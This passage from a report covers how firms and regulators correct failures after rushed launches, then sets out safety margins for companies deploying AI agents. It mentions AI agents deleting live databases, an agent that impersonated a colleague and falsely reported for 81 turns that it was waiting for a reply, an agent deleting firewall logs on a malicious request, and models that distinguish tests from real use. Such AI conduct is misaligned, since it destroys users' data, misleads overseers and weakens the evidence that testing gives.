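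| Cruise | Rivalry with Waymo, promises to investors (fairly good) | Human check before moving after a collision | The pedestrian, later GM | Six hours | 31 days for the software | Little, because GM closed the service |
| Customer service AI | Costs and investors (fair), rivals (weak) | Trial period before cutting staff, check of answers | Customers and employees | A month to 18 months | A month at Commonwealth Bank, unknown at Air Canada | Restored jobs, one small-claims ruling |
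| Coding agents | Fear of missing out (fair), particular rivals (very weak) | Narrow permissions, separate backups | Small operators and their customers | Probably hours or less | About three months for Amazon's reported extra review, otherwise unknown | Too early to say |

### Repairing the part, the firm and the rules

After a delivery rider crashes, a pizzeria owner might replace the brakes on that bike, which corrects the failed part. She might start testing every bike in the rain, which corrects the firm's practice. Or the city might require every delivery business to run such tests, which corrects the industry's rules.

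Firms often repair only the part that failed. After Knight lost $7.5 million in October 2011, it fixed only the system responsible, and ten months later a different system nearly ruined the company. Boeing had repaired MCAS years before it delivered a jet without the four bolts that hold a door plug in place. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's safety management system, its formal routine for finding and dealing with hazards, had been inadequate during the two years before the plug blew out, and that the FAA had not formally overseen it. Those two years began almost three years after the second MAX crash.

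A rule doesn't guarantee good practice either. The Market Access Rule already required the automatic halt that Knight lacked, and eClinicalWorks obtained a certificate by tailoring its software to the test.

Aviation has come closest to correcting all three levels. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. It has an improved angle-of-attack system, and airlines must have similar protection on their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, eleven years after the first crash. The law also seems to have changed what regulators do. When the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 in August, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls. Ten years earlier, it had let Boeing employees approve the stabilizer's safety analysis.

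In July 2026 the FAA also gave Boeing back the final sign-off on every new 737 MAX. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the company and the agency had reached similar findings while they alternated weeks doing the sign-offs. This is encouraging, but Boeing knew throughout that the FAA would be back the following week. The agency's inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, when they might catch a missing bolt before the aircraft is finished. After the blowout, the FAA said it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing (Michigan Public, 2025). The next few years will test that claim better than the alternating weeks could.

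### Five possible explanations

Having to pay for a mistake gives a firm a reason to correct it, but that only partly explains which firms did. Knight's shareholders paid for its error, and the merged company then installed controls like those Knight had lacked. Vendors of hospital record systems paid little for patients' injuries, and usability improved slowly. But the MAX crashes cost Boeing billions, and a jet still left its factory with bolts missing. Commonwealth Bank, whose mistake cost it little, restored 45 jobs within a month. A very large loss can also end a business before anyone finds out whether its new practices work, as happened at Cruise.

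Correction came faster at Cruise than at the hospitals partly because the harm was visible and its cause could be traced. Visibility wasn't enough at Boeing, where the MAX kept flying for four months after the company and the FAA had identified the fault. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake but refused to pay.

Somebody also needs the power to stop the product. California's DMV had it and suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. Congress removed most health-record software from the FDA's authority, and hospitals kept using systems with known faults. But those who have the power don't always use it in time. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in 2018, and Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their router within minutes. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision without an order, although its employees' union had taken the dispute to a tribunal.

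That power is easier to use when people can manage without the product, as they could with the MAX and Cruise's cars but not with hospital records. Seattle's hospital is a counterexample because it made the same ordering system work by preparing better. Coding agents are another, since a developer can revoke an agent's access in minutes, yet this doesn't seem to have led to much correction. PocketOS lost its database nine months after Jason Lemkin publicly lost his. Withdrawing a product stops the harm without correcting anything, and at Knight a partial withdrawal spread the fault to seven more servers.

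Independent investigations with published findings seem to matter most for correcting rules and other firms' practices. The disclosure rules in the 2020 aviation law, for example, address what investigators found about MCAS. Any trading firm can use the SEC's order on Knight to look for the same weaknesses in its own servers. Nobody has published anything comparable on Amazon's outages, so other companies can't tell what to copy or avoid. Two cases count against this explanation. The published findings on the 787's batteries didn't prevent similar problems with the MAX, and Cruise updated its software before any investigator had reported.

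The five conditions seem to work at different levels. Visible harm and the power to stop a product tend to bring a quick repair, and published investigations help with changes to rules. None of the five reliably explains changes in a firm's practices, which Knight and Boeing each failed to make more than once.

Kristina Dahlin, who studies how organizations learn, suggests why no single condition is enough. In Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think*, she describes a review that sorted more than 50 influences into opportunity, willingness and ability. Dahlin treats these three as if they were multiplied together, so an organization that entirely lacks one learns nothing, however much it has of the others. For instance, the FAA had the information and the power to ground the MAX after the first crash, but apparently not the willingness. A weakness of this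 scheme is that after any failure, one can say that one of the three must have been missing.

### Whether organizations learn from accidents

Airlines are good subjects for measuring learning because they have to report their failures and have enough of them to compare. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997. For each airline and year, they calculated how varied the causes of its accidents and less serious incidents had been over the previous three years. Then they checked whether airlines with more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterward, allowing for differences in size, age, profits and the severity of past events.

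Airlines averaged 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. The number of past events made little difference, as each additional event was followed by a rate only about 0.04 lower. The variety of causes made much more difference. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower, and an increase of one standard deviation in variety across all of an airline's events was associated with a rate 1.66 lower.

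Haunschild and Sullivan think that similar accidents encourage simple answers, such as blaming the pilot, while different ones make people look for an underlying cause. An airline executive gave them an example. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without removing ice, and within a year a mechanic had forgotten to replace the covers on both engine drives. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that both people had been trying to keep flights on time.

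Accidents with a single cause were followed by fewer accidents with that cause, but there was no such improvement after accidents with two or three causes. This may help explain why firms so often fix only the part that failed. Knight Capital's error and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes each had many causes, so fixing one of them left out most of what could be learned.

Varied experience mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Those with mixed fleets improved as the industry gained experience, which could mean that they learned from rivals or only that aircraft and regulation got better. Varied experience had no effect on errors caused by faulty equipment, perhaps because an airline can retrain its crews more easily than it can redesign an aircraft it has bought. The study is therefore better evidence about firms' habits than about immature technology.

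*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared what organizations learned from successful and failed space launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. If they continued to lose 11 percent of the remaining knowledge from a failure each year, half of it would be gone in about six years.

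These figures may exaggerate how much organizations learn. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual statistical method on random data, where no learning was possible, and the method still produced strong evidence of learning. If a random series of launches is split after every failure, each complete stretch consists of some successes followed by one failure, so failure always seems to come after successes have accumulated. In a model that counts past successes and past failures separately, past successes then appear to raise the risk of failure, and past failures appear to lower it.

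The same paper applied the method to American liver transplants. The apparent learning was about twice as strong in random data as in the real records. A better method, which looked only at the previous operation, found no learning. A patient's usual chance of dying within a day was about 1.1 percent, and it was 0.74 percentage points higher if the center's previous patient had died that soon.

The paper lists both the airline study and the launch study among those that use similar methods, but it doesn't claim to refute either. The result of Madsen and Desai's launch study is more exposed to the problem because they counted successes and failures since the beginning. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study is probably more reliable, because it used a moving three-year window, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends, and its main finding concerns variety rather than totals.

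### Near misses and forgetting

A near miss gives airlines a chance to learn before anyone is hurt. Using American data from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* that airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines'. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning.

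Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that an event was "obvious" only if it belonged to a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. In 2000 a Southwest jet went through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach. Pilots had used that approach before, and each safe landing had made it look more normal.

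A new technology is unlikely to meet these conditions, because its near misses often don't fit a familiar category. People missed the warnings in the flight from Bali the day before the first MAX crash and in Knight's emails about Power Peg. NASA had a similar warning in 2002, when a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The mission succeeded, and little investigation followed. Insulation later destroyed the Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

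Organizations that do learn may later forget. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a withdrawal or a new boxed warning. These companies then applied for fewer patents and did more drug testing, but the effect wore off. Possible reasons include staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and a long period without trouble. Patents and tests show where a company puts its effort but don't measure how safe its drugs are. Companies may also have applied for fewer patents because losing a product left them less money to invent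 new ones.

By this account, the SEC's withdrawn proposal and the looser checks on hospital software could both be examples of forgetting, or they could be sensible trimming of rules proposed with too much hindsight. Checking whether anyone is still measuring the results helps distinguish the two. The FAA compared its findings with Boeing's before it gave up the final sign-off, whereas ONC stopped requiring the random inspections that might have shown whether its looser rules were working.

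### What six failures can't show

All six cases are in this report because something went wrong. If 1,000 firms launch a product, 600 of them in a hurry, and 1 percent of both the hurried and the unhurried launches fail, six of the ten failures will follow a hurried launch. Anyone who studies only those ten may blame haste, even though it had no effect on the failure rate.

Successful early launches are largely missing from these cases. Some trading firms that were ready for the NYSE's program may have rushed as much as Knight did and been luckier. *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2020) explains Dahlin and colleagues' term "spurious success", which means a good result from a flawed process. Other early launches will have been good decisions, since customers got something useful sooner.

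Six cases are also too few to separate five causes of correction. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and six cases cover at most six of them. Some rows in the table combine very different organizations, and the hospital row covers thousands. Whether a regulator "had the power" to act is easier to judge once the outcome is known. The times aren't strictly comparable either, because Knight's industry has had 14 years to respond and the users of coding agents have had little more than one.

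The selection of cases also obscures those in which competition made firms safer. Several of Knight's large customers stopped sending it orders within days of its trading failure. Dahlin cites the aluminum company Alcoa, where a new chief executive told investors that his one goal was zero workplace accidents. Some investors hurried to sell, but the company's share price later rose dramatically. One company's share price proves little about safety, but it counts against the idea that a firm must give up its competitive position to be safe. Competition also made it easier to take the MAX and Cruise's cars out of service, because customers had alternatives.

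### Was competition the main cause?

The best argument that competition did not cause these failures is that the missing safeguards would have required little. Skipping a second check of Knight's servers or a separate backup at PocketOS gained no useful lead over a rival. Some of the faults, including Power Peg, also predated the race. Seattle's hospital and Knight's competitors faced similar pressure and did better, while the NSA, which had no commercial rival, had an outage during maintenance. No document from the six cases shows that a competitor's closeness led a manager to give up the safeguard that would have prevented the harm. On this view, the common cause is poor engineering and management, and competition is a better-sounding excuse.

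This argument is convincing for Knight and PocketOS. It is weaker for Boeing, because competition with Airbus influenced both Boeing's choice of aircraft and how it presented MCAS. Cruise is in between, because rivalry probably explains how fast it expanded, but nobody has shown that it explains the missing check.

The lack of a document is also weaker evidence than it seems that competition had no influence. The airline's mechanic was in a hurry because his employer cared about punctuality, but nobody told him to leave the engine covers off. People who skip a quick check because they are in a hurry don't write down the reason. Researchers have to detect that kind of influence by comparing many people under more and less pressure, as Hill and Stein did with biologists and Bennett and colleagues did with garages. Both studies found that competition lowered standards, by a lot among the biologists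 and by very little among the garages.

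## Safety margins for companies deploying AI

A company that uses another firm's AI model usually can't repair the model, but it can control what the model can access, how soon somebody notices a mistake and whether anyone can reverse it. Most of the margins missing from the six cases were of this kind, and several would have cost very little. Each of these safeguards can fail, often for ordinary reasons such as a permission nobody reviewed or a backup nobody tried to restore.

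### Limits and automatic halts

An agent can't delete a database that it has no permission to delete. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise companies never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Companies tend to loosen such limits because they are inconvenient. The agencies describe an imaginary company that, for convenience, gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An intruder who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments.

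A limit may also be too coarse. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent needs write access to many files to install security patches. When a malicious employee asks it to delete the firewall's logs, it does, because the access it has for patching also lets it delete logs.

An automatic halt might, for example, stop an agent after 50 deletions in an hour. It has to be able to block the agent's actions, whereas Knight Capital's account limit could not stop its trading. A halt is little help when a single action does all the damage, as at PocketOS. It can also create new errors if it interrupts an agent partway through a task. If the agent is moving customers' orders to a new system, some orders may end up in both systems and others in neither.

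The research system STRATUS deals with half-finished work by making repairs in small batches. It measures how severe the problem is and reverses any batch that has made things worse (*POLAR*, 2026). This works only for damage that the measure captures.

### A second check

A second check helps most when the checker looks at evidence the agent has overlooked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. In another run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

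Wang and colleagues think that independent checks of the unused evidence, together with a few related controls, would have addressed most of the errors. But they studied only failures, so they can't tell how often such a checker would interrupt good work. They also had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, classify the runs.

People are bad at checking a system that is nearly always right. According to Computer Weekly, Singapore's technology regulator warned of this "automation bias", the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. Using a second AI as the checker avoids the problem of human boredom, but it may make the same mistake as the first if both run on the same model.

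### Backups and a tested way to undo

A backup protects a company from an agent only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to the backup. Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, because the copying may have stopped months ago or the copies may contain the same errors as the live data, as they would if an agent had been adding fake customers for a week. A company can check for these problems by keeping copies from several dates and occasionally restoring one to test it.

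*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an AI agent's actions by whether they change anything outside the agent and whether another action can reverse the change. How much of a task is reversible depends on the agent's tools, so a company can work this out before the task begins. It could then ask for human approval only before actions that cannot be reversed, such as making a payment or emailing every customer.

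Undoing an agent's mistake often fails because it restores the wrong thing. In Wang and colleagues' sample, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment, because the payment system doesn't recognize its new request as a duplicate. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that the agent's notes may also describe a situation that no longer exists.

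There is still little research on recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents included a rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. A company therefore has to rehearse its own method, ideally before an accident like Knight's, in which staff tried theirs for the first time.

### Staged rollout and a person who can stop it

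A staged rollout limits the damage from a fault and gives the company time to find it. The rollout works only if its early stages resemble the later ones, and Knight's did not. Even a realistic stage can be too small to reveal a rare fault.

A company should name a person who can stop the system without calling a meeting. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts an outage in which agents try to repair a failing system and make it worse before any person gets involved. The staff would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Knight Capital's staff had similar trouble with a much simpler program. The person in charge should be able to cut off the agents' access first and look for the cause afterward. This won't work if that person is unavailable and has no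 deputy, or expects to be punished for a false alarm.

### An illustration with 10,000 changes a day

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a day to a company's systems, and one in 50,000 is destructive. The company can expect one destructive change every five days. If the damage grows by $1,000 an hour and staff take ten hours to notice it, each destructive change costs $10,000, and the expected loss is $2,000 a day.

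The company could limit how many records one change can affect, so that the damage never exceeds $3,000. It could install an alarm that detects the fault within an hour. Or it could build an undo function that recovers 80 percent of the loss.

| Margin | Loss per destructive change | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Damage capped at $3,000 | $3,000 | $600 |
| Detection within one hour | $1,000 | $200 |
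| Undo recovers 80% | $2,000 | $400 |
| Detection within one hour, plus undo | $200 | $40 |

Adding the cap to the last row makes no difference when the alarm works, because the damage stops at $1,000 anyway. But if the alarm fails one time in ten, the average loss before the company undoes any damage is $1,900 without the cap and $1,200 with it. If a change does all its damage in nine seconds, the alarm prevents none of it, so the company has to rely on the cap and the undo.

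A trial run could easily miss this fault. If the company first gives the agent 1 percent of the work for two weeks, the agent makes 1,400 changes, and the chance that any of them is destructive is less than 3 percent.

Four human reviewers, each working six hours a day, can spend 7.2 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest changes. If the agent's output triples to 30,000 changes a day and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have 600 risky changes to review and 2.4 minutes for each. The company can also expect a destructive change every 40 hours instead of every 120. It could keep the 7.2 minutes by hiring eight more reviewers or by leaving two thirds of the risky changes unread. A company that measures only the agent's output may not notice that it has cut the time spent on each review.

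### Mammography in Sweden

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) tested a different arrangement with 105,934 Swedish women. Half had the usual two readings. For the rest, an AI system sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan.

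The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a screening missed them. The researchers decided in advance that the AI would pass only if they could rule out a 20 percent increase. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed narrowly, and the 12 percent reduction could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, with no more false alarms.

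The trial had several safety margins. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI could never clear a woman by itself. The control group would have revealed a decline in detection that the AI group's results alone could not show. The researchers also analyzed safety in the first 80,033 women, long before the two-year follow-up ended. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, so detection had not fallen.

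Even with these precautions, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The article also notes that the trial used one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

Nearly five years passed between the first enrollment and the full results, and women elsewhere had to wait for the evidence. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light in that time, so the wait did less harm than the number of extra detections would indicate. It still did some harm because some women would have benefited from earlier treatment. Many Swedish regions have since begun using AI for screening, according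 to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. These limits make a wrong choice unlikely to do serious harm, even if the AI performs poorly.

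Human review decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Accounts differ on how often cases are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly checks of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes reviews at least weekly, followed by monthly checks of a 10 percent sample. The difference matters because a patient with the wrong cream may use it until somebody looks at the case.

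According to ABC News, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, and moving to the next stage also requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are good conditions, but 100 patients are too few to rule out a rare harm. If 3 percent of patients had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100. With 500 patients, there would be the same chance of missing a reaction that affected 0.6 percent. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, since a physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it.

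The state's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), adds other safety margins. It limits the pilot to 12 months and to the services in the company's written proposal. The company must keep test systems separate from production systems where applicable, and it cannot disclaim liability to patients for harm caused by the AI's output.

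An earlier Utah pilot exposed a disagreement about who should be able to stop such a program. In January 2026, the state let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason was sound for the first stage, but it won't apply once the AI starts issuing renewals without prior approval. The officials added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The doctors on the board can only advise. After five months, the reviewing clinicians had agreed with the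 AI in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. However, Stanford HAI notes that many patients struggle to reach or afford a physician for a renewal. For them the alternative to the AI may be no treatment, so a longer first stage could also harm patients.

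### Where the comparison with older cases breaks down

The older cases apply best to AI where the fault was in the arrangements around the technology. An agent that can write to a live database needs an automatic halt for the same reason that Knight Capital's order router did. Asking one model the same question twice is a bit like reading one sensor twice, which is close to Boeing's mistake of relying on a single sensor.

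But a general-purpose model may change after a company has tested it. Airlines know when Boeing modifies an aircraft, whereas the vendor of an online model can replace it overnight. Specialized products change too. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that this version gave its highest risk score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. In the trial, that score determined which scans got a second radiologist. The trial didn't test version 2.1, though it looks like an improvement.

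The setting can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the incoming data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. Running a new system silently beside the old one is a cheap first stage that many companies could copy. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

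Many companies use the same few models, so they share the same faults and can all fail on the same day. In one collection of runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a crash in a single provider's content filter ended 26 of 58 failed runs, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A company with a backup supplier should check that it doesn't depend on the same model as the main supplier.

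AI is easier to manage than aircraft in one respect, because a company can switch off an agent much faster than regulators can ground a fleet. This helps only if people can still do the agent's work. A company that has dismissed its customer service staff, or let its engineers forget how a system works, may be unable to switch the agent off without seriously disrupting its business.

### What a firm can afford alone

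Competition is a poor excuse for leaving out safety margins that cost little and hardly delay a launch, such as narrow permissions, a separate backup and a named person who can shut the system off. A firm can adopt these whatever its rivals do.

Human review can cost far more than the loss it prevents. In the illustration above, reviewing all 10,000 changes for 7.2 minutes each would take 1,200 hours a day. At $60 an hour, the company would spend $72,000 a day to prevent an expected loss of $2,000. Reviewing only the 200 riskiest changes would cost $1,440, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than 72 percent of the loss. Once faster detection and undo have cut the loss to $40, even this smaller review is too expensive. A company should therefore usually limit the damage first and reserve human review for changes it can't undo. More review may be justified if much of the harm falls on customers,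 because the $2,000 may not include that harm.

The six agencies are more cautious, and their advice, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, is to plan for unexpected behavior by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That is sensible for a company that only wants to save on wages. But their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would, if taken literally, also rule out using them for urgent security repairs, where waiting may be more dangerous than an occasional mistake.

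One firm will struggle to sustain a long staged rollout if customers won't wait for it and rivals skip it. A rule that applies to every firm reduces this pressure. In Utah, for example, any company that wants to prescribe by AI has to negotiate with the same state office, so a rival can't gain much by refusing all supervision. Rules also protect outsiders better than contracts do, because outsiders have no contract in which to demand a backup. But a rule written for this year's agents may require the wrong precautions next year.

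Some insurers now exclude AI harm altogether, but they could instead cover it and require some safety margins. An insurer can easily ask for proof that a client has restored a backup in the past six months. It would be harder to judge whether an agent's permissions are narrow enough, or to cover thousands of clients whose agents all run on the same model and might fail together.

For small companies, the vendor's default settings probably matter most. The owner of a pizzeria won't read a long government guide to AI agents, but she will probably leave most settings as she found them. If her hosting company keeps deleted data for a week, and her agent starts without permission to delete live records, she has two safety margins without having to think about them. The host pays for a little extra storage, and she loses a few seconds when she wants to delete something. Defaults fail when people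 switch them off to save time, as Alexey Grigorev did before Claude Code erased his course data. A hurried customer or an agent would find it harder to get around a deletion delay that only the host can lift, after calling the owner.
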